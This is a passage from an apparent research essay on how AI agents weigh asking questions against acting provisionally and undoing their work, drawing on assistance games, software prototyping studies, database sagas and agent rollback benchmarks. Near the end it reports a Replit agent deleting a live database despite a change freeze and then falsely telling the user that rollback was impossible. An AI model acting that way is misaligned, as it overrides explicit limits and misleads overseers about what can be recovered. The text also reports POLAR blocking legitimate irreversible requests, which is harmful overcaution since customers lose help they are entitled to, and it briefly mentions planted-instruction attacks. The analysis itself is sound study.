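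By the same reasoning, the fact that people have left something alone is sometimes only weak evidence that they want it. Records stay in a database when nobody does anything, so the years that the 800 lapsed customers' records have been there are little evidence that the firm wants them. A vase in a busy room, by contrast, survives only if people take care. Likewise, silence is evidence of approval only to the extent that a principal who disagreed would have said something.

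A revealing step also shifts effort to the principal, who now has 400 names to read. Most of that reading doesn't help decide between the two goals, since both include all 400. The goals differ on the names the assistant left out. It could show five of those instead, with a note that it has excluded 795 others who haven't bought anything in the past year. The principal then reads only five names and, if Hartmann is among them, doesn't have to notice that the name is missing from the 400. If the note raises the chance of an objection from 80% to 88%, silence from a principal who has read it is enough to reach 95%.

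### Assistance games

REVOIR, the system that counts a likely correction as part of an action's value, models a conversation as an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out an early version of this model. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to work it out.

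In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, θ stands for the person's goal and s for the state of the environment. At each step t the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant an action aᴿ, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The assistant's policy is a rule that chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far. The best policy maximizes the expected total

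E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The sum has no separate term for learning θ. A question is one more action, and the assistant asks it only if the answer should lead to more reward later. The same goes for a draft that the assistant shows in order to see the reaction.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares assistance games with a two-part design, in which one module works out what the person wants and passes its conclusion to another module, which acts on it. Shah, the first author, described the paper's example to TalkRL: a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so a robot that plays an assistance game can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling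 and then finish the pie. The two-part robot can't form this plan, because its acting module can't ask questions and its learning module has no information about what the acting module could do in the meantime.

Shah also described how the combined policy avoids pointless questions. A household robot whose only task is to learn what its owner wants might ask when the owner likes dinner, what colour the owner would paint the house, and where the owner would hide if Martians landed. A robot that plans its work and its questions together can recognise that a Martian landing is unlikely and leave that question until one happens. It can also learn without asking. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie while it is loading the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

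The paper proves that the two designs are equivalent when all the communication comes before all the work, so the advantage of an assistance game depends on mixing communication with work. REVOIR's kitchen agent had to finish its questions before it touched the food, so it could not benefit from this mixing. Shah added that the paper deals only with agents that play the game optimally and does not address how to build them.

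Building such an assistant is hard because its plans must account for everything it might later believe about the goal. Earlier experiments used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same person and assistant play repeatedly, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

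### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the model on a much larger problem. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, including air, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 point for each mistake. So if the assistant ignores what it might learn from the person's reaction, it should place a block whenever it is more than 50% sure that the block is correct.

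The game has both kinds of useful partial work. The assistant needs to know very little about the plan to dig out the foundation, so it can start once the person has marked the outline. Decorations depend on details of the plan that the assistant can learn only by watching.

PPO, a standard training method, mostly failed here. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these estimates to try out sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess. The researchers then train the network on the resulting games and repeat the process.

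They tested it on 1,000 houses that it hadn't seen in training, with a simulated person who imitated recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The person placed or removed 42 (21%) fewer blocks, and the pair finished more of the house. With a more skilled simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the count from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as developers first train chatbots on example answers, reduced it only to 241.

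The simulated person used in training affected how well the assistant learned to help. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight simulations with what those people did. Simulations that always built efficiently were poor predictors of what real players did, and assistants trained with them were the least helpful. The best assistants were trained with simulations that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. An assistant that expects people to act efficiently will presumably also misread their hesitations and mistakes.

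Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built alone, with each of the two trained assistants and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, though this count excludes the effort of watching the assistant and checking its work.

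The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. In one episode it built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others. The player would have had to remove that block anyway, so the correction took no extra effort and saved the player from removing the rest.

The game suits this kind of learning unusually well, because players could easily spot a wrong block by displaying the plan over the building site, and could remove it with one action. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it couldn't ask questions. The study shows that an assistant can learn a complicated goal from how people react to its work, but not whether asking a question such as "How high should the walls be?" would have been better.

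### What a correction means

The assistant in the high-walls example treated one broken block as feedback on the whole wall. A more literal assistant would have concluded only that this block was wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot can become impossible to correct in time if it reads people too literally.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small structure. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. The person puts a block at the side.

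The literal robot assumes that people move as if they were building alone. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. After a side move, the robot's estimate of the chance of A therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and spoils shape A. Starting on top wouldn't have helped the person, because that would have spoiled A immediately. Whenever the robot initially gives A less than a one-third chance, no move by the person can stop it from building B.

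Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that people choose moves partly to be understood. A person who wants B does better to start with the top block, because even a literal robot can then infer that only the side block is missing. If the person starts at the side, the robot might add a second block there by mistake. The robot therefore infers that a person who starts at the side wants A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of A after that one move, whatever it believed at the start.

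This result holds for games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling takes nothing away from the task. The only test is the block example, which involved no human participants. A person who wants B but happens to start at the side would mislead this robot completely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry, but reply that the robot is still more responsive to the person than a literal one. That is true, but people benefit only if they know, or soon learn, how the robot will interpret their actions.

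The principal who wrote "Where's Hartmann? They've been with us for twenty years" could have added the name to the list themselves. Giving a reason makes sense if the principal expects the assistant to apply it to other customers, so the assistant should add Hartmann and look for other long-standing customers. It should also show which names it adds, because the principal may have been thinking only of Hartmann.

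### When the principal doesn't know yet

In an assistance game, the person knows the goal from the start, but real people often don't. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a simple game in which the person is still learning what they want. The person chooses among several options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and learns about them from the rewards they receive. The robot sees these choices and tries to help. If it treats an early choice as a settled preference, it can help the person get more of something they were only trying out.

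This is an argument for showing people an attempt before asking them many questions. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, make a similar point about training robots. People often have to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are least certain what information the robot needs.

Software developers have long disagreed about whether to write down what a program should do or to build a rough version and try it. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two in an experiment with seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles. All the teams had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimates how much work a software project will take. Four teams first wrote a requirements specification and then a design specification. The other three had to build and try out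 a prototype by the halfway point. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give detailed results and add two teams from Aalborg University in Denmark, which wrote the same program in 1990 using a mixture of both methods. The scores run from 0 to 10.

| Average per team | Specification first | Prototype first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
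| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The prototyping teams' programs were easier to use and to learn, while the specifying teams' programs did more and crashed less. This is roughly what one would expect if people must see some things to judge them. A team can write on paper that a program must reject negative numbers, but it can't easily tell from paper whether a menu will annoy anyone. Mathiassen and colleagues point out that a textbook supplied the calculations for this program, and that most of the uncertainty was about the user interface.

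The prototyping teams also worked about 45% fewer hours, almost entirely because they wrote smaller programs. They wrote only slightly faster, at 6.3 lines an hour compared with 5.8 for the specifying teams. Some of the missing code was probably unnecessary, but some was probably useful, since their programs scored lower for functionality.

The evidence is weak. The prototyping teams had an average of 53 months of programming experience against 36, and 18 months against 7 in the language they used, which could explain much of their advantage. The experimenters rated the programs themselves. There were also very few teams, and individual programmers differ enormously. Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First* cites a 1965 experiment in which one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. The Aalborg teams' higher scores don't show that mixing the methods is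 better, since those students had more powerful computers and fewer other courses, and had helped design the experiment.

The experiment also doesn't show whether seeing the prototype was what helped. *Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) suggests that both methods work because the final program is the developers' second careful pass through the problem. That would fit the nearly equal totals for the four scores, 18.17 for the specifying teams and 18.23 for the prototyping teams. If so, an agent could get some of the benefit by making a rough attempt and discarding it before the principal sees anything.

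Such an attempt helps by turning up questions. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security system. The team that also wrote its specification in a precise mathematical language sent the customer about 60 questions, and the other team sent about 40. A larger share of the first team's questions concerned data and exceptional cases, which are easy to overlook in ordinary prose. With only two teams, the difference may have been chance. Still, it suggests that an agent can find questions it hadn't thought of by starting the work and noting where it gets stuck.

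Kwan and Berry also report a case that seems to favour specifying first, although it relied on provisional versions as well. A student named Lihua Ou planned to spend two months specifying a drawing program, but her customer, Berry himself, kept her at it for almost five. Programming and testing then went so quickly that she finished on schedule, after ten months, and also got the program running on a second operating system. Berry already knew what he wanted because he had used prototypes by earlier students. The specification was also a user's manual, which went through eleven versions, some with extensive changes. Berry could react to each version, and the manual was much easier to change than a finished program.

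An attempt can also change what the principal wants. People tend to stay close to the first version they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A principal who would have insisted on inviting the firm's old customers may see a list of 400 names for 450 seats and decide that it is fine. Another may give the same reply after realizing that a smaller event would be better. To tell the two apart, one would have to know how they would have responded to a different draft. If the first list had 1,200 names, the principal who learned something should still choose the smaller event, while the anchored one would end up near 1,200.

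An experiment could vary the first draft at random and compare the final results. None of the studies above did this. The Minecraft players copied a fixed plan, REVOIR's simulated users had a fixed meaning in mind, and each software team produced only one program.

Even without a measurement, an agent should treat approval of its own draft as weaker evidence than it looks. If anchoring reduces the chance that a principal who meant "all customers" objects from four in five to one in two, approval of the 400 names raises the probability that the principal meant "active customers" to only 82%, instead of 92%. The assistant can guard against this by asking "Roughly how many guests do you expect?" before it shows the list, so that it gets a single number the draft can't have influenced. But a question can also anchor people if it suggests that there are only two possible guest lists.

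## Which actions can be undone, and at what cost

An agent that acts provisionally has to be able to undo its work, and some actions are much harder to undo than others.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file or searching the web, and the rest are reversible, compensable or irreversible. In this scheme, an action is reversible only if it has an exact inverse, as when deleting a new file undoes creating it. The customer-list task includes steps from all four classes.

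| Step | Class | Remedy if the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer database, look up the room booking | No change | None needed |
| Filter a copy of the list, draft the invitation | Reversible | Discard the copy or the draft |
| Merge duplicates after saving the originals | Reversible | Put the originals back |
| Send the invitations | Compensable | Apologize, or book a larger room |
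| Book a larger room | Compensable | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Delete the lapsed customers' records without a backup | Irreversible | None |

Whether a step can be undone can depend on the circumstances. Deleted records can be restored if the firm has a good backup, but merging duplicates is irreversible if nobody saved the originals. An agent can therefore often make a step reversible by first copying whatever it is about to alter.

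### Compensation in databases

The idea of compensation comes from database research in the 1980s. A database normally treats a transaction as a unit that takes effect completely or not at all, and it locks the records involved until the transaction ends. This works badly for transactions that last hours or days, because everyone else who needs those records has to wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the saga has to stop after step j, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order by running Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

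The drawback is that other people can see the intermediate results and act on them. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a saga reserves seats on several flights. Suppose one flight has 100 reservations when the saga adds one, and then two other customers book. If the saga has to cancel, it must subtract one from 103 rather than restore the old figure of 100, which would erase the other two bookings. The new total of 102 is correct, even though the database never returns to its earlier state.

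A programmer writes a saga's compensations in advance, and they run when something fails. Recovery is harder for an agent that has misread a request. Each of its steps may have succeeded, in which case it learns they were wrong only when the principal corrects it. It may also have to work out the compensation itself.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues consider the cost to an agent of handling a correction that arrives mid-task. The agent can always clear its own notes and reasoning, so the cost depends on what it has already done to the world. A past action that conflicts with the corrected request adds no cost if it changed nothing. If the action was reversible, the cost is that of performing its inverse. If it was compensable, the agent must compensate for it, and planning cannot avoid this cost. If it was irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy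 the request.

This principle follows directly from the definitions, but it doesn't measure how much effort it takes to undo an action or make amends for it. Reversing a thousand small edits can take more work than writing one apology. The principle does imply that a better language model can't reduce this effort once the agent has acted. Better tools, such as a cancel function, can reduce it, and so can doing the steps in a better order. For example, an assistant that leaves the deletion until last gives the principal the most time to object.

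The researchers also propose a rule for how far back to go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected request. It undoes or compensates for that action and every later one, then makes a new plan from the point just before the conflict. Suppose the assistant guesses that "them" means all 1,200 customers and takes six steps before the principal writes, "Only the active ones, please."

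| Step | Class | What the agent does under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the customer database | No change | Keeps it |
| 2. Drafts the invitation | Reversible | Keeps it |
| 3. Emails the speaker to confirm the date | Compensable | Keeps it, since the date still holds |
| 4. Invites all 1,200 customers | Compensable | Apologizes to the 800 lapsed customers |
| 5. Starts a spreadsheet of replies | Reversible | Deletes it |
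| 6. Sends the caterer the menu | Compensable | Withdraws it |

The earliest conflict is at step 4, so the agent keeps the first three steps. If it started over, it would also throw away the draft, write to the speaker to withdraw the date, and then confirm it again later.

Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point resolves the conflict with the least compensation and lost work, provided that going back further never reduces either. Returning to a later point would leave a conflict in place, and returning to an earlier one would discard sound work. But the proof only compares points in the sequence and does not cover undoing some later steps while keeping others. The menu in step 6 was fine, so an agent that could undo steps selectively would not need to involve the caterer.

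Under the rule, the agent also doesn't check reversible steps for conflicts. If the draft in step 2 began "To all our customers, past and present", the agent would keep the draft. To fix the opening, it would have to notice that the wording was out of date when it made its new plan, and agents don't always drop their earlier assumptions.

### How well rollback worked in tests

The researchers tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent plans an event, arranges a trip or publishes a report. Partway through, the user changes the request, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Another language model then scores the result from 1 to 5, based on the emails the agent sent, the bookings it made and the agent's own account of them. The main experiment consisted of 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The table gives averages per run. Length is measured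 in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Method | Quality | Steps discarded | Steps taken | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Rolls back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Restarts from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Carries on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
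| Ignores the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

Rolling back produced results of about the same quality as restarting and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. In total, however, the agent took only 9% fewer steps than with a restart, and it used 17% more tokens.

Much of the 14.6 comes from the design of the test. The researchers wrote the change to contradict the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always introduced it immediately after that action, so the agent had only about one step to take back. A restart also threw away the eight harmless steps before that action. A separate test varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, rolling back discarded 2.1 steps and restarting discarded 7.7, a ratio of less than four.

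The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, so the agent never had to judge whether it could undo something. The benefit of rolling back also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, well below restarting at 2.48 and no better than ignoring the change at 2.08. Even with DeepSeek-V3, the advantage over carrying on is uncertain because the reported scores for carrying on seem inconsistent. Its overall average is 2.78, but when the results are grouped by the share of reversible tools, it scores at least 2.78 in every group and 3.70 in one.

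In the first row of the table, an agent that knew about the change in advance scored 0.72 points higher than one that rolled back, and finished in about ten fewer steps. A question that revealed the same information before the agent started would have helped a good deal. But asking first can't reveal a change the user hasn't thought of yet, such as deciding halfway through that they would prefer a barbecue.

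### When it pays to keep a choice open

An agent facing an irreversible step can also postpone it. Economists studied this choice in the 1970s, using the example of wild land that nobody can restore once it is developed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving the land for now has extra value if people may learn more about its worth before they have to decide. The OECD, which also credits Henry with the idea, calls this quasi-option value and names three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

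Suppose there is a 70% chance that the principal wants the lapsed customers' records deleted. If so, each week without the records brings 4 units of benefit, because the list is easier to use. If the principal wants to keep them, each week without them does 6 units of harm, because the sales staff can't reach old customers. The task matters for two weeks, and the assistant can delete the records today or in a week.

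| Course | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete today | 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2.0 |
| Wait a week, hear nothing, then delete | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 |
| Wait a week, get an answer, then delete only if it is yes | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Back up and delete today, get an answer in a week, restore if it is no | 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 |

Deleting today is worth 2.0 units. Waiting is worth 2.8 if an answer comes within the week, but only 1.0 if none comes, because the assistant loses a week of benefit and learns nothing. The value of keeping the choice open is the difference between those two outcomes of waiting, or 1.8 units. An answer that arrives after the second week adds nothing. If the assistant isn't sure that the principal will reply, it should wait only if the chance of a reply in time is above 56%.

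The last row shows why reversibility favours acting. With a backup, the assistant gets the benefit of the first week and can still respond to the answer. This is worth 1 unit more than waiting, so the assistant should make the backup if it costs less than 1 unit.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption holds for a principal who is on a plane and will answer on Monday, but not for the one who noticed Hartmann's absence, because the name came up only once there was a list to read. The assistant would have learned nothing by waiting. When the relevant information comes from reactions to the work, the agent should put off the irreversible step and take a reversible one that the principal can react to.

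### Reviewing results afterwards

When language models began to run commands for people, the usual safeguard was for a person to check each command first. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEx* that people often find it easier to judge a result than to read the code that produces it, so they proposed that the agent act first and the user review the outcome. This is risky unless the user can reverse the action. Their program, also called GoEx, carries out a language model's actions, lets the user undo them where possible, and limits the damage from those that can't be undone.

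For online services, a language model writes an undo command for each action, and GoEx records whether the command works so that it can avoid repeating one that failed. Developers who want more certainty can supply their own pairs of actions and undo commands. For databases, the user can choose whether GoEx reverses a change with an undo command or holds the change open until the user approves it. The undo command lets other people keep working but relies on the model having written it correctly. Holding the change open guarantees a clean undo but can make other users wait, which is the problem that sagas were meant to solve.

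When GoEx can't offer a way to undo an action, it restricts the assistant's access. A user might let the assistant read email but not send it. If a request mentions the messaging service Slack, the assistant gets the user's Slack login but not their bank login. Patil and colleagues also suggest that online services should offer dry runs, which show what an action would do without doing it. A dry run of the invitations would show the principal the 1,200 recipients before any invitations were sent.

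Patil and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing the result isn't always best. You can judge a cake by tasting it, but someone who receives an audit report may need to check how the auditors reached their conclusions. The deep research report about the wrong kind of bleeding was more like the audit report. Nothing on the page looked wrong, and a principal who doesn't notice a mistake won't know to undo it. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not test how often users would catch mistakes by reviewing results.

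### What current tools allow

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. It puts actions that are hard to recover from, such as those that need another person's help to reverse, in a separate fifth class. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state, the principal can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

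The researchers drafted labels for the tools with help from AI. They labelled 333 tools as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover from, 18 as compensable and only 31 as restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, again with AI suggestions, and gave the same rating for 75. Most of the changed ratings made the tool harder to undo, and Sufi kept the "restorable" label for just one of the 31 tools that had it. Two people using the same definitions could evidently disagree about many of these tools, but exact undo looks rare in both sets of ratings.

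Such labels did not reduce how often an agent would interrupt people in ordinary runs. The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent and counted the points at which a guard based on the labels would have asked for approval, letting restorable actions go ahead and asking about the rest. They compared it with a simple rule that asks before any action that writes or changes something. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

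The guard did better against attacks, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent reads. In 29 runs, the researchers could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused before all 29 and the simple rule before 18. The 11 extra cases all arise because the guard asks for approval before the agent visits a web page after reading data, since the visit could leak that data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard's figure fell to 18. The replay involved no people, so it can't show whether anyone would have refused.

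A stricter approach is to block every action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. In tests on simulated customer service tasks, with six language models and three kinds of business, the agents' average task score rose in only 8 of 18 combinations. Weaker models improved on airline tasks, perhaps because they made more mistakes for POLAR to block. But the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail ones. Customers sometimes want things that can't be undone, and an agent that refuses to do them can't help with those requests.

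Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in agents that keep information from one task to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works in this area and found 27 with any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Rollback in the 27 can mean correcting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, or undoing an effect on the outside world such as a payment. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss most of it. Their survey covers research on agents, though, and ordinary databases and version-control programs have offered undo for decades.

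### What people have seen and done

Zhai and colleagues class sending an email as compensable, with a follow-up correction as the remedy. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting it doesn't remove what the readers know. Which view fits depends on where the harm comes from. If the assistant wrongly invites the 800 lapsed customers, too many people may come, and a second email can prevent most of that. If it puts all 1,200 addresses in the "To" field, the harm is that every customer can see who the others are, and a second email can't remove that knowledge.

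Compensation also tends to become harder as people act on what they have received. An apology sent ten minutes after the invitation causes the firm a little embarrassment. A week later, an apology may not be enough, because some of the lapsed customers may have bought train tickets and the caterer may have hired extra staff. Some reversible actions become irreversible with time. Replit, whose AI agent builds software for users, lets customers on one of its plans restore a live database to any point in the past seven days, according to its *Data recovery* page. After that, a deletion nobody has noticed is irreversible unless somebody kept another copy.

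Other people's later work can also block an undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, simulated a colleague's edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this erased both edits. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were to the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

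The researchers found similar problems elsewhere. In one test, the agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, a command meant to remove the agent's latest change instead removed a contributor's later change and left the agent's in place. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab restored text typed into a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a box with formatting. The researchers chose these cases to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. However, they show that checking whether the database looks as it did before is the wrong test for shared data. If the assistant merges duplicates on Monday and a salesperson adds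 a telephone number to one of the merged records on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy will erase the number.

### Many small steps

An agent can take many steps that are each easy to undo but that together take the principal a long time to reverse. Suppose the assistant rewrites all 1,200 addresses in what it takes to be the firm's preferred format. If checking and reversing each one takes 30 seconds, reversing them all takes ten hours, not counting the time the assistant spent making the changes.

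Reliability also falls as the number of steps rises. If each undo works 99% of the time and failures are independent, 100 undos will all work only 37% of the time. POLAR scores a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step, so 100 good steps get the same score as one. This sensibly prevents an agent from hiding one irreversible action among many harmless ones, but the score doesn't account for how small risks add up.

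The usual solution is to save the state at intervals and undo the steps as a group. A saga can have save-points, so that after a failure the system compensates only for the steps since the last one. Patil and colleagues suggest something similar for agents. If the assistant copies the address column before it starts, it can undo all 1,200 changes at once, as long as nobody else has edited the column since. The agent should also treat the whole batch as one action when it decides whether to ask. A question about the address format clearly justifies an interruption when it affects 1,200 customers, even though it wouldn't for one.

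### When the agent is wrong about what it can undo

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back would not work, but he got the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case", and then that it had worked.

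As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge what the agent said. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

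The deletion turned out to be reversible, but that doesn't justify the agent's decision to risk it. The agent had been told explicitly to change nothing, and an agent that thinks it can't restore data has every reason to ask before deleting it. Its mistake about the rollback could have done further harm, because a more trusting user might have given up on the data. Before an action, the opposite mistake is probably more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes it can undo a step will see little reason to ask.

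The rule for one question can be used to calculate how reliable an undo has to be. Take the earlier example, in which the assistant is 70% sure of its guess, the principal notices every error, and a question, a correction and redoing the work each cost 1 unit. Suppose that when the undo fails, the firm loses the full 20-unit difference between a right and a wrong result, which is about as much damage as an unnoticed error does. Acting is then better than asking only if the undo works at least 93% of the time.

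An agent's own opinion is poor evidence that an undo will reach that level. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequences that POLAR finds as hypotheses, not proof that recovery will succeed. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an edit as restorable from a saved copy only once it has confirmation that the copy exists, but it doesn't check that the copy is complete. GoEx can first test a proposed undo command on a small mock database. The assistant could do something similar by adding a dummy customer to the database, deleting it and restoring it from the backup before touching the other 800 records.

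## How the length of a task changes the cost of a late answer

When a principal corrects a wrong guess, the agent has to redo whatever it built on that guess, which in a long task may be most of the work or almost none of it. Suppose the assistant starts work on Monday assuming that "them" means 400 guests, and learns on Friday that it meant all 1,200 customers. How much it has to redo depends more on how much of its work relied on that assumption than on how many hours it worked.

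### Commitment

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, define commitment as the share of an agent's actions so far that depend on a missing fact. They write C(t) for commitment at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, and VOI(t) for the value of learning the fact at that time. They propose the bound

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

The reasoning is that the agent can't take back committed actions, so a late answer can improve only the remaining work. In the earlier example, an answer at the start was worth 6 units. If 40% of the work that depends on the answer is already committed, the answer is now worth at most 3.6 units. It may be worth less, because fitting an answer into half-finished work takes effort.

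Suppose two tasks have ten steps each, and the answer arrives after the fifth. In the first task, the assistant chooses the guest list, then orders a printed card for each guest, addresses the cards and posts them. Every step depends on the list, so commitment is 1 and, by the bound, the answer is worth nothing. The second task has ten separate jobs for the event, such as booking a projector and confirming the speaker. Only the eighth, sending the invitations, depends on who the guests are, so after five steps commitment is 0 and the answer is still worth the full 6 units.

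The bound assumes that the agent can't redo its work, which is true of posted cards but not of a filtered copy of the list. If the work is reversible, a late answer keeps most of its value, and the agent only has to redo the steps that depend on it.

The definition also fails when the steps don't build on each other but all depend on the same fact. Suppose the assistant is reformatting addresses in ten batches and doesn't know which format the firm prefers. After five batches, all the work it has done depends on the format, so commitment is 1, yet an answer would still let it format the other five correctly. For the bound to hold here, commitment has to be measured as the share of all the dependent work, finished and unfinished, that the assistant has already done, which is one half.

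The rule for one question gives a rough limit on how much an agent should do before it shows its work. In the earlier example, with a principal who notices every error, the limit was about 2.3 units of redoing. If each step that depends on the guess takes 0.1 units to redo, the agent can take about 23 such steps. Steps that don't depend on the guess don't count toward the limit, so a 200-step task may stay within it. If more than 23 steps depend on the guess, the agent can show its work partway through, and once the principal confirms the guess, the agent won't have to redo those steps.

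### Supplying the answer partway through

Gulati and colleagues tested how the value of an answer changes during a run. They used 84 tasks with information missing from the instructions and sorted the gaps into four kinds: the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or threshold) and the context. They expected answers about goals to lose value fastest, since the goal shapes every later step. They expected answers about inputs to lose value gradually, because only some steps use the data and the agent can often find it itself.

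The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use outside software tools and take 6 to 20 actions. TheAgentCompany has office tasks on a simulated company's systems that take 6 to 49 actions. SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that involve repairing real computer programs and take 1 to 121 actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

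Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition the agent had full instructions from the start, and in another it never received the missing fact. In the other five, the researchers inserted the fact at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model needed with full instructions. The message read like an afterthought, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions.

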